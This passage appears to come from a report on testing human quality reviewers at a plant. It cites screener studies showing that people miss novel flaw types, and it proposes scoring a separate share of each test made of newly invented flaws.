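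The tests should also include problems that reviewers haven't seen before. In the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, the 21 screeners working as normal found 79% of weapons they knew from training but only 58% of new ones, with the same rate of false alarms. Becker and colleagues found that when all the planted targets were of one type, people became no better at finding the other type. If every planted problem is a change of supplier, reviewers may score well and still miss a software update that altered how the sealing machine measures temperature.

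Gan and Gan point out that a tool may fail because the work has moved outside what it can handle, which leaves people to deal with unfamiliar cases without it. The plant could set aside a fifth of each test for kinds of flaw it has never used before and report the score for that part separately. It would need to invent new kinds after each test.
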